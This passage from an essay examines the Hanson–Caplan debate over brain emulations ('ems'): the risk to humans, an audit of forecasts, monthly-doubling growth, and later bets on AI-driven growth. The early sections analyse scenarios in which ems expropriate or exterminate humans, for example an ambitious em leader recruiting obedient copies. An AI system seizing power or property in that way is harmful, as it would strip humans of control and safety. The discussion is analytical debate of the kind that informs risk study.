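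The 0.5% figure is Caplan's assumption. It looks low by historical standards, since it amounts to one expropriation every 5,000 subjective years, and no human legal order has protected the same class of owners for that long. Hanson compares humans to retirees, whom hardly any society has robbed as a class. Caplan calls humans rentiers, people who live on returns from property and contribute no work. Revolutionary governments in Russia and China took the property of such people within the last century or so.

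Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic. He said Caplan had misread him as offering more reassurance than he could give, since a reasonable hope is different from "don't worry". Caplan replied that he was asking only whether his argument was wrong and why, not for guarantees.

In October 2016, Caplan reported on Econlib that Hanson had eventually admitted in the Soho Forum debate to a 30% chance that ems would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant "at most" 30%, and was not sure what he had actually said. Even as an upper limit, 30% is high for someone whose book describes humans as comfortable retirees. In *Human Legacies*, published that December, Hanson named wars and revolutions among ems as probably the main long-run risk to humans, and expected slow em retirees to help humans prevent them.

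### Caplan's dilemma

In a postscript to his review on Bet On It, Caplan wrote that owners would select ems so heavily for docility that the ems would pose no serious threat, even in the long run. His objections therefore leave Hanson with a dilemma. If ems have human psychology, humans are in danger and the comfortable retirement Hanson predicts for them is unrealistic. If ems have the psychology of robots, humans stay in charge, but most of what Hanson says about em life is wrong. The dilemma doesn't depend on whether ems are conscious, because an em that felt nothing but behaved like an ambitious person would be just as dangerous.

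Replying to the docility objection, Hanson allowed for a middle case in which ems might be somewhat more submissive and workaholic than today's workers, yet similar enough for comparisons with humans to be useful. In the book he predicts that ems will be more agreeable, peaceful and law-abiding than people now, and also more religious and more often married. Plenty of people who would never join a revolution fall in love and go to church, and the traits that make ems dangerous are mostly different from the ones Hanson describes in his chapters on em life. Caplan's position is also compatible with this middle case, since he claimed only that a large majority of ems would probably have little human personality.

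So the middle case can support many of the book's details, but it is much harder to use it to show that humans would be safe. To keep the risk of expropriation down to 1% in a calendar year of 40 generations, ems would have to hold the risk per generation to about 0.025%, or one expropriation in 100,000 subjective years. Being somewhat more law-abiding than today's workers hardly seems enough for that. A mild majority may not help much either, because obedient ems would also obey an ambitious em leader, who could recruit by copying.

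Letting ems own property might protect humans better than relying on ems' docile personalities. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive argues that AIs with property would have a stake in the existing legal system, and that expropriation is unattractive even when it is easy, because everyone fears being next. Hanson makes a similar argument about retirees. But enslaved ems would have no such stake, so the most dangerous arrangement would be to enslave ems who still had ordinary human ambitions. Caplan relies on docility to exclude that case. Even if ems owned property, humans would not be fully protected, since governments have often confiscated the property of one unpopular minority and left everyone else's alone, and humans would be an easy minority to identify.

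The dilemma therefore damages Hanson's hopes for humans more than his forecasts about ems. He can accept the danger and keep most of the book's claims, and by October he seems to have done roughly that.

### What human extinction would cost

When Hanson rated Caplan's three worlds in June, he reinterpreted the question as asking about the value of the entire future, because one of the worlds ended in human extinction. On his scale, 0 was the worst possible future and 10 the best. He gave a 2 to humans continuing without any AI until they naturally go extinct, and a 5 to reaching the em era with a decent chance of continuing further. If biological humans died out a year into the em era, he lowered the rating to 4.9.

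Treated as ordinary expected values, these ratings make reaching the em era worth 3 points and the survival of biological humans within it worth 0.1. Hanson should then accept at most about a 3% chance of losing the em era to ensure that humans survive it. He should also prefer an em era that certainly kills every human to a long human future without AI.

Caplan wrote on Econlib in 2016 that he had expected and feared this, and that it explained the book's lack of interest in mankind. He was sure that Hanson would be horrified to see robots kill everyone he knew, and could not understand why Hanson felt no need to reconcile "his near-horror with his far-optimism". "Near" and "far" are Hanson's own terms for concrete and abstract thinking, and in the book he warns that abstract thinking is better for making a good impression than for making good decisions. Caplan was not even slightly worried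 that robots would wipe out mankind, and later backed this view with a bet. But he thought that such an extinction would be worse than any disaster in history, and that even infinitely many ems could not make up for it.

Hanson defended himself twice in the comments. He said that Caplan's horror made sense only to people who believed that moral value belongs solely to creatures with many atoms that have exactly eight protons (oxygen, which makes up most of the body's weight), and he called this a "bizarrely numerological moral theory". He also denied being indifferent, arguing that if the total value of the future is huge, a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a huge harm.

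The second defence is correct as arithmetic, but it does not answer Caplan's accusation that Hanson treats extinction as a minor drawback of progress, because the loss is still small next to a 3-point gain. The first defence assumes that Hanson and Caplan disagree only about consciousness. A reader, Peter Gerdes, agreed that Hanson's ratings were reasonable if ems have experiences. Yet someone could believe that ems feel as much as humans do and still think that no number of happy ems compensates for killing more than seven billion people. Caplan did not need to take a position on that, because if ems feel nothing, even an infinite number of them would do nothing to offset the deaths.

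## Testing the forecasts: the five-page audit and the economy that doubles every month

Hanson wrote that anyone can find a few mistakes among hundreds of forecasts, and that hearing about those few doesn't tell readers how good the rest are. So he had asked Caplan to rank the whole book against what tenured social science professors would produce. Caplan (2016) had put him near the top for number of forecasts but only at the 20th percentile for accuracy, and had said that at least 90% of the details would be wrong if ems were docile slaves.

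If Hanson gets at most a tenth of the details right and still beats a fifth of the professors, those professors must be terrible at this task, which is a reason to doubt the standard as well as the book. Ranking by average accuracy also rewards caution. A professor who made 10 forecasts and got 5 right would outrank one who made 300 and got 60 right, even though the second had twelve times as many correct forecasts.

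Hanson answered by listing forecasts that he thought hold regardless of ems' personalities. Ems can multiply fast, which pushes wages down and growth up. Traffic congestion sets the size of cities, and employers save on training by teaching a few copies and using many. He then challenged Caplan to check five random pages.

### The audit

Caplan limited his audit to three of the book's six parts (economics, organisation and sociology) and used a random number generator to pick pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336. On Bet On It, he quoted 23 passages, commented on each and decided that Hanson was "only 80% wrong", though he admitted that he didn't quite know how to score the audit.

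Hanson did his own recount, setting aside four passages: one that Caplan said he could not judge, one where they disagreed about the word "participate", and two that he thought Caplan had misread. Of the remaining 19, Caplan accepted 7 and disputed 12, or 63%. By Hanson's count, six of those disputes arose only because Caplan expects docile ems, and without them Hanson's forecasts would be just 31% wrong. That figure counts all six as agreements, but nobody knows what Caplan would have said about those passages if he expected ems with ordinary personalities. Excluding them is fairer and gives 6 of 13, or 46%.

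The recount also favors Hanson in how it treats the seven passages that Caplan accepted. Caplan called three of them "Very vague, but ok" and accepted a fourth, on humans as the retirees of the em world, only on the assumption that ems are robot-like. On the other hand, eight disputes, not six, depend on what kind of ems there are. For example, Caplan's doubts about product variety assume robot-like ems, and his claim that humans will keep all the wealth assumes that ems own nothing. Leaving out all eight lowers the disputed share to 36%.

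| Way of counting | Disputed passages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's recount | 12 of 19 | 63% |
| Six docility disputes count as agreements | 6 of 19 | 32% |
| Six docility disputes dropped | 6 of 13 | 46% |
| All eight disputes about docile or enslaved ems dropped | 4 of 11 | 36% |
| Vague acceptances dropped, retirees passage counted as disputed | 13 of 16 | 81% |

So Caplan was right that a lot depends on em personality, at least in these parts of the book, but he found few other errors, as Hanson said.

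Two of the four remaining disputes concern cities. Caplan pointed out that telecommuting had not changed cities much so far, and asked why virtual beings would need to live near each other. Hanson replied that fast ems notice communication delays even across a city. The physics supports him. A signal in optical fibre takes about 0.3 milliseconds to travel 30 kilometres and back, which would feel like a third of a second to an em running at 1,000 times human speed. If the other em were 3,000 kilometres away, the wait for each reply would feel like half a minute.

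Caplan did better on security. Hanson had written that well-designed computers can be secure from theft, assault and disease, and Caplan asked why computer viruses would not trouble ems the way germs trouble people. Hanson cited operating system kernels that engineers can prove secure. But a kernel is only the core of a system, and proving it secure does not stop someone from tricking or bribing an em who has the password. In the last of the four, Caplan suggested that innovation might no longer come mostly from many small improvements if the innovators were so alike. Hanson had no idea what Caplan meant, and it is hard to see why similar people would produce bigger ideas rather than fewer distinct ones.

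Five pages are too few to settle much, and nobody has tested the percentile ranking. If the 19 passages were independent draws from the book, a 95% confidence interval around Hanson's 63% would run from about 41% to 81%. The real uncertainty is larger because neighbouring passages share assumptions. Caplan also chose which passages to quote, from about 35 claims that Hanson counted on those pages. More importantly, the audit measured how often Caplan agreed with the book, while Hanson had asked about agreement with the academic literature. Hanson complained that he had cited many sources and Caplan had yet to cite any.

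### Two arguments for monthly doubling

The first passage in the audit says an em economy should grow "much faster" than ours. Caplan found this reasonable, but he took "much faster" to mean a few extra percentage points a year. In the book, Hanson suggests that output could double every "month, week, day, or even faster", and uses one month as a concrete figure. Caplan called this the book's "single craziest claim", and it is the subject of his ninth objection.

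An economy that doubles every month multiplies its output by 4,096 in a year. Caplan said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate of the world economy, which is now about 3% a year. Doubling that rate would multiply output by about 1.06 in a year.

Hanson starts from a common textbook formula in growth theory, which makes output proportional to K^⅓L^⅔, where K is capital (machines and buildings) and L is labour. Doubling the machines while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only 26%, so an economy cannot keep growing quickly just by adding machines. But an em is a worker that a factory can build. If the economy doubles its machines and its ems together, output doubles too, and the larger output pays for building more of both.

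This explains why growth could be fast, but not why the economy would double every month. Rich countries own capital worth roughly three years of output. Even if one invested everything it produced and nothing wore out, its capital would take about two years to double. Monthly doubling would require about 25 times as much output per unit of capital. Cheap ems would raise that output by letting factories run all night with as many workers as they could use, but the theory does not account for a 25-fold increase.

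Hanson bases his estimate of the economy's doubling speed on manufacturing. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Bet On It, he notes that some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took just as long, a printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times longer, in five weeks. He concludes that today's manufacturing could copy itself within a few weeks to a few months. But the hard part is the half that the printer can't print, which includes motors and electronics. Making those takes chip factories, mines and power stations, which would also have to double every month.

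In his other argument, Hanson extrapolates from history. By his usual round figures, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers, and every 15 years under industry. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold and then 67-fold. A similar jump in the next era would make output double every three to twelve weeks, somewhat slower than the one week to one month he gives in the book. He calls this "only a weak clue" but one of the few available.

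The clue is weak even by that description, because it relies on two jumps and on how they are described. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025) uses the same three eras but forecasts only sustained double-digit growth, with a doubling time measured in years.

A 2021 report by Tom Davidson for Open Philanthropy offers a causal explanation, which is better evidence than a pattern alone. On this account, growth accelerated over the last 10,000 years because extra output fed more people, who produced more output and more technology. This feedback loop ended in the late nineteenth century, when families stopped having more children as they got richer. Ems would restore it, since output could again buy more workers. This is a good reason to take growth well above Caplan's limit seriously, but the report defines "explosive" growth as more than 30% a year, and an economy that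 doubled every month would grow that much in less than twelve days.

### Bottlenecks

Caplan thought the printer argument had "superficial appeal" but left out hundreds of bottlenecks. Zoning alone could slow growth to a fraction of Hanson's rate. Even the friendliest governments regulate a great deal, especially technologies that threaten people in power. Natural resources and good locations are also limited. If ems turned out to be bad at any crucial task, biological humans would have to do it at their usual pace.

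Hanson replied that someone could have used the same argument to show that farming and industry would never speed up growth. Obstacles probably did delay both, but people eventually overcame them. He expected delays for ems too, and said his book was mainly about what happens afterwards. He also asked whether Caplan really thought the obstacles would last when removing them might let one city or nation dominate the world.

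This last point is strong against zoning. A city that produced a thousandth of the world's output and doubled it every month would match the rest of the world in about ten months, and a government that expected this would have a strong reason to issue the permits. The point is much weaker against physical limits, since the city would still need ore and machinery from suppliers whose output was not doubling every month.

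In his rejoinder to Hanson, Caplan argued more precisely that overcoming some bottlenecks is not enough, because monthly doubling requires overcoming "an accelerating series" of them. For example, people use about 20 terawatts of power, and about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the earth. If energy use doubled every month along with output, it would exceed that sunlight in just over 13 months. Ems could get around this limit by getting more value from each unit of energy or by leaving the planet. One of Hanson's readers assumed this growth rate and estimated that ems could surround the sun with solar cells in about two years.

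Much of the book would still hold if growth were slower. Wages would still fall to the cost of hardware if output doubled once a year. But an em era with the same number of doublings would last 12 to 24 calendar years instead of one or two. Hanson could then no longer say that biological humans hardly have time to change, and their risk of losing their property would accumulate over a much longer period.

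### One in a million

Caplan also objected to how Hanson handled evidence for the claim that ems, if they came, would make the world economy double every month. He argued that a claim this fantastic starts with a prior probability near zero, and that a couple of flimsy arguments cannot make it likely. He said one in a million was a generous estimate of its probability.

By Bayes' rule, the odds on a claim after seeing some evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Starting from a prior of one in a million, Hanson would need a ratio of about a million to reach even odds, and about 10,000 to reach 1%. Suppose the two historical jumps were a hundred times more probable in a world where ems bring monthly doubling than in one where they don't. That would be impressive evidence, but it would raise the probability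 only to one in 10,000.

The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the prior, and Caplan gave little support for his. Most fantastic claims are false, but that does not show that only one in a million is true. His number is also too low to account for the chance that he is mistaken about how economies work. If there is a 1% chance that he has badly misjudged the bottlenecks, and a 10% chance of monthly doubling in that case, the total probability is at least one in a thousand.

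Hanson suspected that Caplan was relying on intuition and would have given similarly low odds to manned flight in 1850 or space flight in 1900. Caplan answered that people were already flying in 1850, presumably thinking of balloons, and that predicting an invention is very different from predicting that it will quickly transform society. The distinction is fair, and his doubts about speed fit the historical record, since farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took generations. But a forager who dismissed faster growth as fantastic would have been right for a very long time and then wrong about one of the most important changes in human history.

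Caplan also accused Hanson of "mechanically applying standard growth theory" to a situation nobody designed it for. That criticism also applies to Caplan's own argument, because he predicted that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree with him, and their experience comes from economies that cannot manufacture workers.

### Caplan's bets on AI

Caplan applied similar reasoning to AI in January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm. In *AI Bet!*, he put the base rate for new technologies "grossly overpromising and underdelivering" at 95% or more, and wrote that enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. He bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, $500 that no AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. Barnett wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that Caplan had won 24 public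 bets in a row.

Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm, an A that would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan had expected a C that year and a B in three years. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, though he still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. He suspected the model had seen his answers online, so he gave it an exam for a new course with no earlier tests. GPT-4 got the highest mark in the class, Caplan reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. The bet formally runs until 2029, but Barnett should win easily with any of today's leading models.

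One of Caplan's readers had warned him that someone who always predicts that a new technology will disappoint will be right 95% of the time but will miss every technology that matters. The exam result does not refute Caplan's claim about growth, however, because passing an exam does not involve obstacles to growth such as building permits.

By July 2023 Caplan was betting Barnett on economic growth itself. Barnett wins if real world output exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30% in any year before 2043. Caplan staked $2,000 worth of an S&P 500 fund against $500. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, he makes the same argument he made against Hanson, including the "hundreds of bottlenecks". He called the political ones "especially insurmountable" and asked how output could more than double in a year when getting the right building permits takes a decade. Barnett can win with much less than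 a doubling, so the bet is harder for Caplan to win than his question implies.

Caplan later bet Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, on the growth of the world economy. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise, he pays $1,000. Caplan writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that he expects AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. Quadrupling output in 20 years requires about 7.2% annual growth. Twice today's growth rate would only slightly more than triple output, so to win through growth, Karnofsky needs a slightly faster rate than the one that would have amazed Caplan in 2016.

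Caplan bet the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would not end the world by 2030. He paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if Caplan wins (*My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, 2017). In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan made a similar bet with Greg Colburn. He still scoffed at the idea that AI would cause human extinction, but granted that AI had developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected.

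Hanson has applied his growth argument to AI. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him predicting another jump in growth, most likely from AI, which could mean ems or something much less like a human mind. In *Robots took most jobs insurance*, on Overcoming Bias, he called it plausible that machines would take most jobs quite suddenly, and proposed assets that would pay workers if they did. But he was fairly sure that most investors still saw that prospect as remote.

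### Growth forecasts in 2026

Economists are now having a similar argument about AI. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and one of his researchers has predicted that the economy will double repeatedly in the 2030s. Moll and Imas (2026) collected these predictions and rejected them in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They accept that AI's abilities are exploding, but they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4–5% more reasonable. Anthropic's own growth scenarios range from 2.4% to an "extreme" 15.4%, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026).

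Benjamin Moll also bet against explosive growth. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. MacAskill's side wins if real US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, by the end of 2033. At these odds, the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sides with Moll.

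| Forecast or threshold | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's em economy | 409,500% | 1 month |
| Caplan's growth bet with Barnett | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Anthropic's extreme scenario | 15.4% | 4.8 years |
| Moll's bet (US, per person) | 15% | 5 years |
| Caplan's bet with Karnofsky | 7.2% | 10 years |
| Twice current world growth | about 6% | 12 years |
| Moll and Imas's expectation | 4–5% | 14–18 years |

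Caplan's guess about economists looks good so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms all software engineers and robots can do every task in autonomous factories. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, and the median economist expected that even if it happened, growth would be like that of the best periods in recent American history. Without that assumption, the median forecast in every group, including employees of AI companies, was growth of 2.5% a year. Some economists do expect more. In *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, Cole (2026) reports that Anton Korinek, who now leads research at Anthropic, warns that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years, though he does not predict monthly doubling there.

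Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two camps differ more in their starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI. Caplan and Hanson had the same problem, since both took ems as given and still disagreed about growth by a factor of thousands.

The economist Charles Jones has developed a more exact version of Caplan's worry that slow humans would hold everything up. In his model, tasks are like links in a chain, and the ones machines cannot do limit total output however fast the others improve. He thinks AI will probably transform the economy, but expects only modest effects on growth for a decade or two, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate that output will be just 4% higher by 2040, as Coey (2026) notes in *Why Economists and AI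 optimists talk past each other*. But if AI eventually automated nearly every weak link, Jones thinks growth could exceed 5% a year, according to 冷眸's Chinese translation of his article, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026).

Few of Jones's weak links remain in Hanson's scenario, because an em can do any mental work that the original person could, and with a robotic body it can do physical work too. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that its model of the economy still produces explosive growth near full automation, even after its researchers added investor uncertainty and the cost of moving workers between jobs. In that model, growth is already 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated. Caplan's remark about humans taking up the slack is therefore a better argument against fast growth from today's AI than from ems. Against ems, he has to rely on bottlenecks that more workers cannot remove, such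 as permits, land, raw materials and the time it takes to build a factory.
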